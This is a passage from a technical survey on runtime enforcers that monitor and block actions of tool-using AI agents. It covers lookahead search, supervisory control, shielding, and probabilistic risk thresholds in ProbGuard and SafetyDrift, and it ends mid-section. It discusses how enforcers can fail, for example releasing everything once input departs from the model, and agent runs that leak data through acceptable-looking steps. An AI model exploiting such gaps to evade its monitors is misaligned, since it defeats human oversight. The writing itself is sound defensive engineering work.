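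Urgency is the condition that uses the model. It requires the enforcer to release everything as soon as every possible continuation passes through a compliant point, even if the run may not stay compliant afterwards. Suppose an agent always purges its first copy but may leave a second one in the folder. The enforcer releases the first copy and its purge, then holds back the second copy until a purge follows. A weaker version, also in the journal article, requires immediate release only if every complete run ends within policy, so the enforcer could delay even the first copy.

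Another of their examples shows that a model may remove only part of the delay. A program writes a string that must end with "!" or "?", and an enforcer without a model stores the whole string until it receives one of these characters. Under a model in which the program always writes three letters and then "!", the enforcer can pass on each letter immediately. In a variant, a string whose second letter is "a" may finish without the end character, so the enforcer has to hold the first letter until it receives the second.

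To test for urgency, the engineer changes the policy automaton so that no event leads out of an accepting state. The changed automaton accepts every sequence that has been compliant at some point. The engineer then combines the model with the complement of this automaton, which accepts all other sequences. The result accepts the possible runs that never reach a compliant point. If no such run is possible from the current pair of model and policy states, the enforcer releases what it has stored. The engineer can compute the answer for every pair in advance, so each decision during the run takes constant time. In the largest test that Pinisetty and colleagues report, a traffic-light controller with 11 model states and 243 policy states, a Python program computed a table of 2,673 entries in about 0.22 seconds.

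For the record-copying agent, suppose holds arrive only between sessions and the harness purges every copy before it closes a session. In a session without a hold, a compliant point follows every copy, so the enforcer can release the copy at once. If the agent is responsible for the purge, the condition fails, because the agent may end its session without purging. Reliable knowledge of this kind is therefore more likely to come from ordinary code around the language model than from the model.

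Pinisetty and colleagues also show that predicting later events with a model doesn't help if every prefix of an allowed trace is itself allowed, because their enforcer then never needs to store an event. A policy made up only of prohibitions meets this condition if the agent may stop at any time. The result also assumes that stopping is always safe. A model can still help with a prohibition if an outside event could violate it after the agent has stopped.

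The soundness condition has two gaps. It accepts an empty output even if the policy requires some action, so an enforcer can satisfy it by blocking the whole run. It also covers only inputs that are in M. If the input departs from the model, no continuation in M remains, so the urgency condition is trivially true and the enforcer releases everything it has stored. In the file example, a program that writes a fourth letter instead of "!" would trigger this, and its string might never get an end character. An engineer who adopts the method should add an out-of-model check like the one in Cimatti and colleagues' monitors, and choose a safer response than release.

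### Events that the enforcer can't refuse

The search for bad prefixes assumes that outside events will be favorable. In the liftable-hold policy, it allows a copy under a hold because the legal department might lift the hold later, even though the agent can't make that happen. To guarantee compliance, an enforcer must instead treat outside events as moves by an opponent.

Supervisory control, which Ramadge and Wonham developed in the 1980s for factories and similar systems, divides events into those a supervisor can disable (controllable) and those it can't (uncontrollable). The supervisor keeps the system within a set K of permitted prefixes. This works only if K is closed under uncontrollable events, meaning that if u is in K and an uncontrollable event e can follow it, ue is also in K. If a hold can turn a permitted prefix into a dead end, the supervisor has to remove that prefix from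 K by disabling the controllable action that led to it. The synthesis method looks for the largest K that meets the closure condition, so that the supervisor disables no more than necessary.

Pinisetty and colleagues note that a supervisor forms a closed loop with the system it controls, whereas their enforcer sends nothing back to the system that emits the events. Tool-using agents fit the closed loop better, because refusals usually go back to the agent.

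Standard supervisory control also requires that some route to a completed run remain open, but this route may include uncontrollable events. It would therefore accept a copy under a liftable hold if no uncontrollable event could prevent the run from being completed by lifting the hold and purging the copy. To guarantee an allowed ending, an engineer has to require a strategy that reaches one whatever the surroundings do.

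Shielding applies the game view to learning agents. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) computes a shield from a safety rule and an abstract model of the environment. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. An action counts as safe only if the agent can still keep to the rule afterwards, however the modelled environment behaves.

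According to Pinisetty and colleagues, the earlier shields of Bloem and co-authors are for systems that can't pause, so they must produce an output immediately at every step. When a violation becomes unavoidable, the shield may deviate from the system's output for up to k consecutive steps. If a second violation occurs within those k steps, the shield enters a fail-safe mode that ensures correct output, regardless of how far it deviates from the system's. An enforcer for tool calls can usually wait, so it needs such a mode less.

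### Computing what the agent can guarantee

We assume that the agent completes one action and then at most one outside event occurs, unless the action ended the session. Let W be the set of states from which the agent, when it is about to act, can guarantee an allowed ending. The engineer builds W in rounds:

- W₀ contains only "ended within policy".
- Wᵢ₊₁ contains every state in Wᵢ, plus every state in which some action leads into Wᵢ whatever outside event follows.

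The engineer stops when a round adds no new states. The result is called a fixed point because applying the step again leaves it unchanged. The number of rounds is at most the number of states. The backward search adds a state if any single event, including an outside one, leads from it into the set, while this computation requires an action that works no matter which outside events occur.

We return to the original Rule 2, with permanent holds, and let a hold arrive after any action. The first round adds "hold off, copy absent" and "hold on, copy absent", because ending the session is safe in both. The second round adds "hold off, copy present", because the agent can purge there, which leaves no copy even if a hold arrives straight afterwards. The third round adds nothing, so "hold on, copy present" and "violated" stay outside W.

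The enforcer allows an action if every state that can follow it is in W. Copying with no hold in force leads to "hold off, copy present", which is in W. But a hold may arrive immediately after the copy, which would put the run in "hold on, copy present", a state outside W, so the enforcer has to refuse the copy. The same is true of every copy, so the strict rule forbids copying altogether.

Without the turn-taking assumption, a hold could arrive after the enforcer has approved a purge but before the storage system carries it out, so the agent couldn't guarantee a purge even from "hold off, copy present". An engineer can avoid this race by having the storage system check for a hold and delete the copy in one indivisible operation. But if the purge then fails because of a hold, the copy is still there and the agent is in the dead end.

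If the number of calls is limited, the state also has to include how many remain. Suppose the agent has two calls left, and ending the session uses one. Making a copy would leave only one call, but the agent would need two, one for the purge and one to end the session. Without the count, the computation would not account for this.

The next table shows how the answer depends on what the legal department can do during a session. It uses the changed Rule 2, which forbids purging only while a hold is on. "Possible" means that an allowed completion exists after the copy, and "guaranteed" means that the agent can ensure one.

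| Legal department's options during a session | Copy with no hold on | Copy under a hold |
|---|---|---|
| Places holds, never lifts them | possible, not guaranteed | impossible |
| Places holds, may lift them | possible, not guaranteed | possible, not guaranteed |
| Places holds, always lifts them in time for a purge | guaranteed | guaranteed |
| Neither places nor lifts holds | guaranteed | impossible |

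An enforcer that refuses only bad prefixes blocks the two cells marked "impossible". One that requires a guarantee also blocks the three marked "possible, not guaranteed". The two enforcers make the same decisions if the legal department always lifts holds in time, but the engineer has to include that promise in the model, for example with a clock that limits how long a hold can last. The agent also needs a way to wait until the hold is lifted.

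Engineers can reduce how much the strict rule blocks by changing the surroundings as well as the model. The storage system could offer a copy tool that first reserves the record, so that the legal department's system delays any new hold until the purge. A hold could then no longer arrive between the copy and the purge, so the enforcer could permit copying. The legal department would have to accept the delay, which may be reasonable for a few seconds but not for an hour.

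### Putting a limit on how long a duty stays open

An agent that can purge the copy may still delay doing so. If sessions have no time limit, it can keep the copy for hundreds of steps while an allowed completion still exists at each one, and a hold may arrive at any of those steps.

*Prompt Runtime Enforcement* (Anand, Germerie Guizouarn et al., 2025) studies this kind of delay in reactive systems, where the enforcer must give an output in every cycle and can't store events for later. Such an enforcer can ensure that a prohibition holds at every step, but it can only aim to satisfy a more general rule eventually, and it might postpone that forever. The paper's enforcer therefore takes a bound k and never leaves the rule unsatisfied for more than k steps in a row. The paper characterises the automata for which such an enforcer exists and also studies whether k can be computed when it isn't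 given in advance.

With k = 3, Rule 1 would be false after the copy and could stay false for two more steps, but the fourth step would have to be the purge. At that step, an enforcer that can only refuse actions would reject everything except the purge, and one that can issue actions would issue the purge. A hold could then arrive at only three points instead of an unlimited number. A hold at any one of them would still break the guarantee, so the strict enforcer still forbids the copy. The bound helps an engineer who is willing to accept a small risk, because it limits how long each copy is exposed.

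### How a wrong model changes the refusals

A model can include futures that never happen or leave out futures that do. The effect depends on the blocking rule.

| Blocking rule | Model includes too much | Model leaves something out |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse if no allowed completion exists | misses dead ends | over-blocks |
| Refuse unless the agent can guarantee compliance | extra outside events: over-blocks; extra agent options: allows unsafe actions | missing outside events: allows unsafe actions; missing agent options: over-blocks |
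| Hold back until every continuation reaches compliance | delays harmless actions | releases actions too soon |

Suppose the model includes the possibility that the legal department lifts a hold during a session, but the department never does. An enforcer that permits any action with an allowed completion will then permit copying under a hold, which leaves the agent with no way to comply with the policy. If the model wrongly excludes that possibility, the same enforcer will refuse copies that the agent could have purged after the hold was lifted.

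Adding a possible outside event to the model as a precaution makes an enforcer that requires a guarantee stricter, while it can only make an enforcer that looks for any allowed completion more permissive. If the model includes mid-session holds that never occur, the enforcer that requires a guarantee refuses every copy for no benefit. If the model leaves out holds that do occur, this enforcer permits a copy and a hold then traps the agent.

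For a reliable guarantee, the engineer should model every outside event that might occur but only those agent options that are certain to work. If the model assumes that the purge tool always works, the enforcer may allow a copy that the agent can't remove because the storage system goes offline afterward. If the model omits a working second purge tool, the enforcer may refuse copies that the agent could have removed.

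Monitoring under assumptions can detect some of these errors. Cimatti and colleagues prove that narrowing an assumption never makes a verdict less specific. It can change "unknown" to "violated", for example, but never the reverse. This holds even if the narrower assumption is false, so a definite verdict is not evidence that the assumption is true. They also show that a definite verdict lasts only while new observations fit the assumption. For example, the enforcer might refuse a copy on the assumption that holds never end mid-session. If the legal department then lifts a hold, the verdict changes to "out-of-model". The enforcer could then return to the rules-only automaton for the rest of the session, at least if it is meant to refuse only bad prefixes.

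An out-of-model verdict can reveal that the model omits a possible future, but not that it includes an impossible one. If the model includes lifts that never happen, no session contradicts it, because a lift might still have come later. Refusals can also hide errors. If the model omits a purge tool and the enforcer therefore refuses every copy, the agent never has a reason to use the tool, and the logs won't show that it works. An engineer can look for such errors by trying the refused actions in a test environment.

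A model's likely errors depend partly on its source. Pinisetty and colleagues list design documents, already verified properties, static analysis (examining a program's code without running it) and automata learning as possible sources. A model built by static analysis tends to include too many futures, because the analysis often keeps behaviour it can't rule out. A model learned from logs can easily omit rare events, such as a mid-session hold that occurs once in ten thousand sessions.

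Learned models also tend to record the agent's habits, which are better expressed as probabilities, instead of its abilities. If an agent has never purged a copy without a reminder, a model built from its logs may contain no purge after a copy. An enforcer using that model would treat every copy as certain to lead to a violation, although one reminder might have been enough to get the copy purged.

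## Choosing how many steps to look ahead

The backward search and the computation of guarantees both need a complete model before the run starts. An engineer may not have one, because an agent can discover new records or gain new tools during a session. *Limited Lookahead Policies for the Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Moulton, Marasco and Rudie, 2020) illustrates the problem with a controller that directs aircraft around a small airfield. With five aircraft in the air, the model has about 600,000 states, and it changes whenever an aircraft arrives or leaves. Without a complete model, an enforcer can examine only the next few steps and do so again after every event.

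### Branches that reach the edge of the window

Chung, Lafortune and Lin (1992), in *Limited lookahead policies in supervisory control of discrete event systems*, proposed this scheme for supervisory control. After each event, the enforcer goes through five steps:

1. It builds a tree of everything that can happen in the next N events.
2. It marks the branches that break the policy.
3. It decides how to treat the pending branches, which reach the edge of the tree without breaking the policy.
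4. It rules out any action after which outside events alone could lead to an unacceptable branch, or after which no acceptable branch can be completed.
5. It permits the remaining actions and waits for the next event.

The third step calls for an assumption. A conservative enforcer counts pending branches as illegal, and an optimistic one counts them as legal.

In the liftable hold example, Rule 2 forbids purging only while a hold is on. The agent proposes a copy under a hold, so the enforcer examines what could follow "hold, copy". We assume the legal department may lift this hold and will not place another. We also leave out calls that change nothing, such as copying the same record again.

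| Steps examined after "hold, copy" | What the tree contains | Conservative | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "purge" and "end" violate the policy; "lift" is pending | refuse the copy | allow the copy |
| 2 | "lift, end" violates the policy; "lift, purge" is pending | refuse the copy | allow the copy |
| 3 | "lift, purge, end" is an allowed completion | allow the copy | allow the copy |

At depth 3 the enforcer finds an allowed completion, but searching deeper would not show that the agent can guarantee one, because only the legal department can lift the hold.

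The original conservative rule is slightly stricter than the one in the table. *Extension based Limited Lookahead Supervision of Discrete Event Systems* (Kumar, Cheung and Marcus) restates it as discarding every legal sequence that fills the whole window, including finished ones. It would therefore need a depth of 4 to accept "lift, purge, end". The extra step lets the enforcer check whether an outside event could follow. Nothing follows the end of an agent's session, so an enforcer for agents doesn't need that step.

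### How each attitude goes wrong

A conservative enforcer over-blocks when compliant work takes longer than its window. Suppose an agent has to move ten files between two systems, one call per file, and may not end the session with only some of them moved. An enforcer that looks five steps ahead blocks the first move because the job can't be finished within those five steps. Kumar and colleagues give an abstract version where a process is complete only after every M events. With a window of M events, the original conservative rule blocks the first event.

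A conservative enforcer never leaves the agent without a route to an allowed ending, provided that its model is correct and it finds such a route at the start. It permits an action only after finding complete routes to an allowed ending within the lookahead window. Each step along a route shortens what remains, so the rest still fits within the window at the next check.

An optimistic enforcer has no such protection. Suppose holds are permanent and the agent must request a purge token before it can purge. After "hold, copy", requesting the token breaks no rule, so an optimistic enforcer with a one-step window allows the copy. With a two-step window, it would detect that purging with the token breaks Rule 2 and that ending the session breaks Rule 1. The one-step enforcer detects this only after the copy is in the folder. Moulton and colleagues use the term "run-time error" for a position from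 which the enforcer can no longer find any safe course.

Looking more steps ahead can only make a conservative enforcer more permissive and an optimistic one stricter. A conservative enforcer never permits more than an optimistic one, however far each looks ahead. If the problem has a solution, an enforcer based on full analysis of the same model permits at least as much as the conservative one and no more than the optimistic one.

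An engineer can apply both attitudes to the same tree. If they agree on whether to permit or refuse an action, full analysis would reach the same decision, so only the actions on which they disagree need a deeper search.

### When a finite window is enough

For some problems, a finite N gives exactly the same decisions as full analysis. The bounds below start from the current prefix, so the first of the N steps is the action the enforcer is deciding on.

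The choice is easier when the policy contains only prohibitions and the agent may stop at any time. The enforcer can refuse any forbidden action when the agent proposes it, so it only has to look ahead for violations that outside events could cause before the agent's next turn. If at most two outside events can occur in a row, a depth of 3 is enough for an optimistic enforcer, but a conservative one needs 4 because it must confirm that no third outside event can follow. If outside events can continue without limit, there are no such bounds.

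Obligations require a longer view. Let a safe stopping point be a point where the run complies with the policy and no outside event can come next. A conservative enforcer needs a window one step longer than the longest stretch from one safe stopping point to the next. For an optimistic enforcer, the relevant stretch runs from a safe stopping point to a point where an outside event could make the run illegal, with no other such point on the way. (The start of the run counts as a safe stopping point in both measurements.)

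These windows can be long. In the airfield example, Moulton and colleagues first found that no controller could satisfy all the rules, because neighbouring controllers could send aircraft faster than the airspace could clear them. They added spacing rules and a limit of five aircraft, which gave a solvable model with about ten million states. An optimistic controller then needed a window of at least 29 events. No window was long enough for a conservative controller, because another aircraft could always arrive before the airspace was empty. They found a long enough window, of 33 events, only after changing the problem to count every safe arrangement of aircraft as an acceptable stopping point.

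An enforcer that refuses only bad prefixes can often look fewer steps ahead, because it needs to find just one allowed completion. Every state that isn't a dead end or a violation has a shortest allowed completion. Let D be the length of the longest of these. If the enforcer finds no allowed completion within D steps after the proposed action, none exists. A conservative enforcer that accepts finished sequences at the edge of its window is therefore exact at depth D.

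With liftable holds, D is 3 because the state farthest from an allowed ending is "hold on, copy present", and its shortest completion is "lift, purge, end". D is also the number of rounds in which the backward search adds new states. An engineer who can't run that search can estimate D from the longest clean-up procedure the policy might require. If the estimate is too low, the conservative enforcer will over-block.

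### Stopping the search when the answer is clear

Searching to a fixed depth wastes effort on easy decisions. If no copy exists, the agent can end the session immediately, so the search can stop after checking a single one-step branch. If a copy exists and no hold is in force, the search can stop after checking the two-step branch "purge, end".

Chung, Lafortune and Lin later developed a variable lookahead policy, which searches forward until the decision is clear or it reaches a preset limit. Moulton and colleagues describe how it rates each point in the tree as safe, undecided or bad, in order from best to worst. If outside events can occur at a point, it gets the worst value those events lead to. Otherwise, it gets the best value the agent's actions lead to. An enforcer that refuses only bad prefixes would use the best value everywhere, since it checks only whether some allowed completion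 exists.

Moulton and colleagues report that in the original simulations, the variable policies expanded significantly less of the tree than the fixed-depth ones. The version with no preset limit performed best on average.

An undecided value is also more useful to an engineer than an assumption, because the enforcer can spend more time on that action or pass it to a person. A fixed assumption turns the same uncertainty into "allow" or "refuse" and leaves no record that the enforcer was uncertain.

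To shorten the search, the engineer can also store the calls that normally discharge each open duty and have the enforcer try those first. If they lead to an allowed ending, the enforcer can stop searching. It can also save the completion it found and reuse the remainder at the next step, as long as the agent follows that route and no outside event has changed the state.

### Assuming that anything can happen beyond the window

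Kumar and colleagues avoid choosing an attitude by extending the tree where Chung and colleagues cut it off. Their enforcer treats every sequence of events as possible after the first N events, and computes which actions are acceptable against this larger set of futures. The set always includes the real future, so the enforcer never permits more than full analysis would, again provided that it finds an acceptable course at the start.

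The method helps most with prohibitions. Suppose a customer can send any number of messages after the agent opens a ticket, and no rule limits them. The original conservative rule blocks the agent from opening the ticket, no matter how many steps it looks ahead, because a long enough series of messages always reaches the end of the window. The extension-based enforcer checks the rules against what could happen past the window, finds that no number of messages would break them, and allows the ticket.

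When a policy includes obligations, the method still requires the completion to fit inside the window. Otherwise the enforcer might rely on a purge beyond the window when no purge tool exists. This restriction limits the benefit to at most one extra step of lookahead. At depth N, the extension-based enforcer permits at least as much as the original conservative rule at depth N, but no more than that rule at depth N + 1.

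Kumar and colleagues tested their enforcer by hand on a small database problem. One transaction writes a value and commits, while another reads the same value, writes it and commits. The enforcer must allow only interleavings equivalent to running the transactions one after the other. With windows of 0 or 1, it allowed nothing. Windows of 2 and 3 allowed some interleavings, and a window of 4 matched full analysis.

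### What depth costs when an agent has 20 tools

If an agent can make b different calls at each step, there are bᴺ possible sequences of N calls. With 20 possible calls and 5 steps, that is 3.2 million sequences, ignoring arguments. Checking them all at one millisecond each would take about 53 minutes per decision. If each call can take ten different arguments, the number rises to 200⁵, or 320 billion. Outside events add more possibilities.

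Most of these sequences differ in ways that don't matter to the policy. Suppose only three of the record-copying agent's 20 calls, "copy", "purge" and "end", affect the two rules, and the other 17 read, search or draft. The engineer can group those 17 as "no effect", which reduces the tree to 4⁵, or 1,024 sequences.

The enforcer can look further ahead if it searches policy states instead of sequences, as the backward search does, and examines each state only once. The four open-session states have 16 relevant transitions between them, counting holds and lifts, so the enforcer never has to examine more than 16, however far ahead it looks.

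Searching by state also helps an optimistic enforcer detect dead ends. After "hold, copy" under a permanent hold, the agent can read files indefinitely without breaking a rule, but it has no lawful way to finish. In a tree of sequences, "read, read, read" reaches the edge of the window at every depth, so an optimistic enforcer that judges branches only by the steps inside the window never detects the dead end. In a search by state, reading leads back to a state the enforcer has already examined, so the enforcer doesn't count it as a new chance of finishing lawfully. Chung and colleagues' optimistic scheme avoids the problem by assuming that the enforcer can tell whether an unfinished branch still has a lawful completion. Kumar and colleagues object that this requires knowledge from beyond the window.

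*Variable lookahead supervisory control with state information* (Hadj-Alouane, Lafortune and Lin, 1994) presents a search that uses states in this way. In the worst case, the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of states it expands. A later paper by the same group, *Centralized and Distributed Algorithms for On-Line Synthesis of Maximal Control Policies* (1996), explains that with no preset depth the search gives the same result as full analysis in advance. The enforcer also stores the value of each state and reuses it later in the run. According to the 1996 paper, a preset depth remains useful when the number of states is infinite, when the enforcer knows only part of the model, or when it must answer by a deadline.

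As before, the states must record everything that can affect a later verdict, such as the number of calls left or the total refunded so far.

When an action includes a number, the enforcer can test an inequality instead of trying every possible value. Suppose the policy caps total refunds at €100, and the agent has paid nothing yet but still owes one customer €40. Another refund of x euros leaves room for that payment exactly when x ≤ 60.

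In *Symbolic Limited Lookahead Control for Best-effort Dynamic Computing Resource Management*, Berthier, Marchand and Rutten use inequalities of this kind to control quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of processes handling web requests. Their tool computes a controller before the system runs. On the largest model they tried at both depths, this took 0.12 seconds for one step of lookahead and 41.28 seconds for two.

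### Setting the depth and the attitude

An engineer can choose the depth as follows:

1. Group the calls by their effect on the policy state. If the resulting states are few enough to search completely, set no depth limit.
2. Otherwise, list the actions that open a duty. For each one, count the calls and outside events needed to discharge every duty that could then be open and to end the session. Start with the largest count as the depth.
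3. Estimate the size of the tree at that depth and compare the search time with the delay that users will accept. Winacott (2012), in *Limited Lookahead Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, developed methods for making such estimates before choosing a depth.
4. If the search is too slow, stop it at a time limit and treat whatever remains as undecided.

The attitude matters only for undecided actions, and the engineer can set it separately for each action. The choice depends mainly on whether the agent could undo the action if it turned out to lead only to a policy violation.

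| Result of the search | Next action can be undone | Next action can't be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed completion found | allow | allow |
| No allowed completion exists | refuse | refuse |
| Undecided | allow, then check again at the next step | search deeper or ask a person; refuse if the answer is still unclear |

Saving a draft email can be undone, so allowing it on an overly optimistic assumption does little harm. Sending the email and making most payments to outside accounts are irreversible. For these actions, a completion that depends on an outside event calls for the same caution as an undecided result.

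The engineer has to judge whether the policy, as well as the software, allows an action to be undone. Under a hold, Rule 2 forbids deleting a copy even though the storage system can do it, so the enforcer should treat the copy as permanent. If the agent can cancel a reservation only until a deadline, the enforcer can allow the reservation while there is still time to cancel, but it must determine before the deadline whether keeping the reservation would lead to a violation.

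Optimistic decisions also need a plan for when they fail. Kumar and colleagues point out that databases can tolerate occasional blocked transactions because a rollback undoes the steps that caused the problem. They suggest using a more permissive enforcer where blocking is rare or recovery is easy, provided a recovery mechanism exists. For an agent, the enforcer could keep a list of the reversible steps taken since the last point where the session could have ended within policy, and propose undoing them in reverse order.

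Berthier and colleagues offer a looser alternative called best-effort control. When their controller finds no safe choice, it permits anything the system can do. A second version returns to a safe state in one step whenever possible. They recommend these techniques for non-critical systems. In one simulated run, a best-effort controller was meant to keep equal numbers of two kinds of request handler active. It missed that goal at one step and then met it again. Uneven numbers of handlers do no lasting harm, but an agent allowed every action at a dead end could purge a record under a legal hold. An enforcer for agents should instead keep its prohibitions in force and hand the session to a person.

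## Blocking on an estimated probability of violation

When an agent copies a record under a liftable hold, it can comply only if the legal department lifts the hold in time. An enforcer that refuses only bad prefixes and one that requires a guarantee both ignore how likely that is. An enforcer can instead estimate the probability of a violation, usually from records of past runs, and intervene when the estimate passes a threshold.

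### The risk of copying under a hold

The usual model is a Markov chain, which is a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each other state at the next step. An engineer builds and uses one as follows:

1. Record complete runs of the agent.
2. Reduce each step to a state that keeps only the facts relevant to the policy, such as whether a hold is on and whether a copy exists.
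3. Count how often each state follows each other state, and turn the counts into probabilities.
4. Compute the probability that a run starting in each state will reach a violation.
5. During a run, look up the state that the proposed action would lead to, and intervene if its risk is above the threshold.

Suppose that in the logs, the legal department lifts a hold at 10% of its opportunities, and that it has ten opportunities between the copy and the end of the session. Suppose also that the agent always purges as soon as it is allowed to. The run then ends in a violation only if the hold is never lifted, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An enforcer with a threshold of 30% blocks the copy, while one with a threshold of 40% allows it.

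The risk depends on how many opportunities are left in the session. It is 12% with 20 left and 59% with five. The state therefore has to include that number, just as computing guarantees required including the number of calls left.

The risk also depends on how reliably the agent purges. If it remembers to purge in only 80% of the sessions in which a release comes, the chance of a compliant ending is 0.65 × 0.8, or 52%, and the risk of a violation rises to 48%. Reminding the agent could bring the risk back down to 35%, but no lower, because there is a 35% chance that the legal department doesn't issue a release.

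If the session can close at any moment, the engineer solves an equation instead of multiplying. Suppose that at each step the legal department lifts the hold with probability 10%, the session times out with probability 5%, and otherwise nothing changes. Let x be the risk while the hold is on. Lifting the hold reduces the risk to 0, a timeout raises it to 1, and no change leaves it at x. So x = 0.10 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 + 0.85x, which gives x = 1/3.

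A larger chain has one such equation for each unfinished state. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) solves these equations together for agent runs that end in either success or failure. Let Q be the matrix of probabilities of moving between unfinished states, and let R be the list of probabilities of moving from each unfinished state directly to failure. The risk of eventual failure from each unfinished state is given by (I − Q)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix.

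### How ProbGuard decides when to intervene

*Pro2Guard* (Wang and Sun, 2025) applied this method to household robots and self-driving cars. A revised version for ASE 2026, a software engineering conference, renamed the system ProbGuard. *Pro2Guard* was the only study of probabilistic safety among the 38 that Dantas and colleagues surveyed.

ProbGuard describes each state by a list of yes-or-no facts, a technique called predicate abstraction. *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (2016) had already used it on system logs, for example by replacing a counter with a record of whether it exceeded 1. In one household example, ProbGuard tracks whether a fork is inside the microwave and whether the microwave is on. Its learned chain gives a 4% risk of reaching the dangerous combination at the start of the task and a 34% risk once the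 fork is inside. If the user accepts a risk of at most 5%, ProbGuard intervenes when the fork goes in, two steps before the hazard. But at a 34% risk, about two-thirds of the runs that reach this point would never have led to the hazard.

The 2025 version of ProbGuard checks the state after an action has run, so the fork is already in the microwave when it intervenes. The robot can take the fork out again, but an agent can't take back an email or purge a copy under a hold. For actions like these, an engineer has to predict the resulting state and look up its risk before the tool runs.

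ProbGuard can ask the user to decide, ask the language model to reconsider, or carry out a preset action such as halting. When it asks the model to reconsider, it provides the current state and an explanation of the risk. Computing a risk during the run took about 430 milliseconds, so Wang and Sun computed the risks in advance and stored them. This reduced the time per decision to between 5 and 28 milliseconds.

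### Fewer unsafe runs and fewer finished tasks

Wang and Sun compared ProbGuard with the rule engine AgentSpec on a household agent running on the language model GPT-4o mini. The table gives the results for each threshold, which is the estimated risk above which ProbGuard intervened.

| Enforcement | Risk threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
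| AgentSpec | – | 19.79% | 59.38% |
| ProbGuard, halt | 10% | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| ProbGuard, halt | 30% | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| ProbGuard, halt | 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| ProbGuard, halt | 70% | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| ProbGuard, reconsider | 10% | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest setting nearly eliminated unsafe runs, but completion fell by 49 percentage points. Part of that fall may be desirable, because a run that reaches its goal counts as completed even if it also enters an unsafe state. However, only 40.63% of runs without enforcement were unsafe, so at least 18.75% were both safe and completed. Under the strictest setting, at most 10.42% were, so the share of safe, completed runs fell by at least 8 percentage points.

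The real loss may be much closer to 49 points. Without enforcement, the unsafe and completed runs add up to 100%, as they would if every run either entered an unsafe state or completed its task safely.

With a threshold of 50% or 70%, halting left more runs unsafe and completed fewer tasks than AgentSpec. At the lower thresholds, ProbGuard was safer than AgentSpec but completed fewer tasks. Asking the agent to reconsider reduced task completion far less than halting at the same threshold, although it left 14.07% of runs unsafe. With this setting, the agent finished 47.74% of its tasks. The "80.4% task completion" in the paper's abstract is a share of what the agent completed without enforcement.

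For the driving tests, the 2025 version reports how many violations the system predicted and how early. The 2026 version adds false-alarm rates, which were 0%, 75% and 100% at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Each threshold is the minimum acceptable probability of staying safe, so 0.7 is the strictest. The table converts these thresholds to estimated risk.

| Intervene when risk exceeds | Scenarios with the violation predicted (2025) | Lead time (2025) | False alarms (2026) |
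|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7 of 7 | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |
| 50% | 7 of 7 | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 70% | 1 of 7 | 0.35 seconds | 0% |

The 2025 abstract highlights the strictest setting, which predicted every violation up to 38.66 seconds ahead. But that setting had a false-alarm rate of 100%, so it doesn't distinguish dangerous drives from safe ones. The most permissive setting raised no false alarms but missed the violation in six of the seven scenarios. In the remaining one, its warning came about a third of a second before a collision.

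The estimated risks help explain this. In the collision scenario, the chain gives a 42% risk of a collision when the car is moving with nobody ahead, 47% when it is almost stationary with nobody ahead, and 57% when it is moving and another vehicle has priority. A 30% threshold triggers an intervention in all three states. The risks are so high partly because Wang and Sun tested scenarios that an earlier project had selected for producing traffic violations. The same chain would greatly overstate the danger in ordinary traffic, where violations are rarer.

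### What thirty traces can support

ProbGuard learned each chain from 30 traces of one household task or one driving scenario. For its statistical guarantee to apply, it needed between 530 and 100,000 traces for the household tasks and between 185 and 1,016 for the driving scenarios. The guarantee therefore does not apply to the chains used in the experiments.

The guarantee takes the form "probably approximately correct". With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated risk differs from the true risk by no more than ε. To achieve this, the 2025 version requires each state to have a minimum number n of recorded departures:

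n ≥ (2/ε²) · ln(2m/δ) · [¼ − (|½ − p| − ⅔ε)²]

Here m is the number of states and p is the observed frequency of a transition out of the state. In an example by Wang and Sun, the chain has ten states, p is 0.2, and the estimate should be within 0.05 with 99% confidence. This requires almost 1,090 departures from the state, so 400 are not enough.

Small errors in single transitions can also add up to a large error in the final risk. The proof in the 2026 version includes a factor for this sensitivity. The required number of departures grows at least with the square of that factor, so some tasks require many more departures than others.

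The record-copying agent shows why so many observations are needed. Suppose the engineer has seen 30 opportunities to lift a hold, and the legal department did so in three. The best estimate of the chance of release at each opportunity is 10%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.5% to 26%. The probability of no release in ten opportunities could then be anywhere from 5% to 70%. With 300 releases in 3,000 opportunities, that range narrows to between 31% and 39%. An enforcer with a threshold of 30% should refuse the copy in the second case, but there is too little data to decide in the first.

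Small samples can also miss transitions that are possible. Plain counting gives these a probability of zero, so the enforcer would treat them as impossible. ProbGuard uses Laplace smoothing, which adds a small constant α to the count of every transition the engineer marked as possible. If state i has k possible successors and the logs contain nᵢ transitions out of it, including nᵢⱼ to state j, the smoothed probability of moving from i to j is (nᵢⱼ + α)/(nᵢ + kα).

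Smoothing prevents false zeros but can make the estimated risk too high when there are few traces. Suppose the logs contain 30 departures from "hold on, copy present". Three lead to a release, 27 change nothing, and none is a forbidden purge. With α = 1, the forbidden purge gets a probability of 1/33, or about 3%. If the run stays in this state for ten steps, the estimated risk of a purge rises to 26%. With 3,000 departures and still no forbidden purge, the ten-step risk is 0.3%. An engineer with few traces should therefore recompute the risks with a smaller α and see whether the enforcer's decisions change.

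When there is little data, the enforcer can also report a range instead of a single number. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* computes such ranges for every transition. For one of its simulated agents, it estimates a 3.4% chance of succeeding directly after a retry, with a 95% interval from 0.4% to 9.2%. If the range for an action's risk includes the threshold, the enforcer can handle the action like an undecided result in a lookahead search.

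### Why SafetyDrift predicts that every run will fail

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, applied Markov chains to office work. They studied sequences that leak data even though each step looks acceptable, such as reading a confidential file, writing a summary and emailing it outside the company. They recorded 357 runs of an agent based on Claude Sonnet, covering 40 tasks in a simulated environment.

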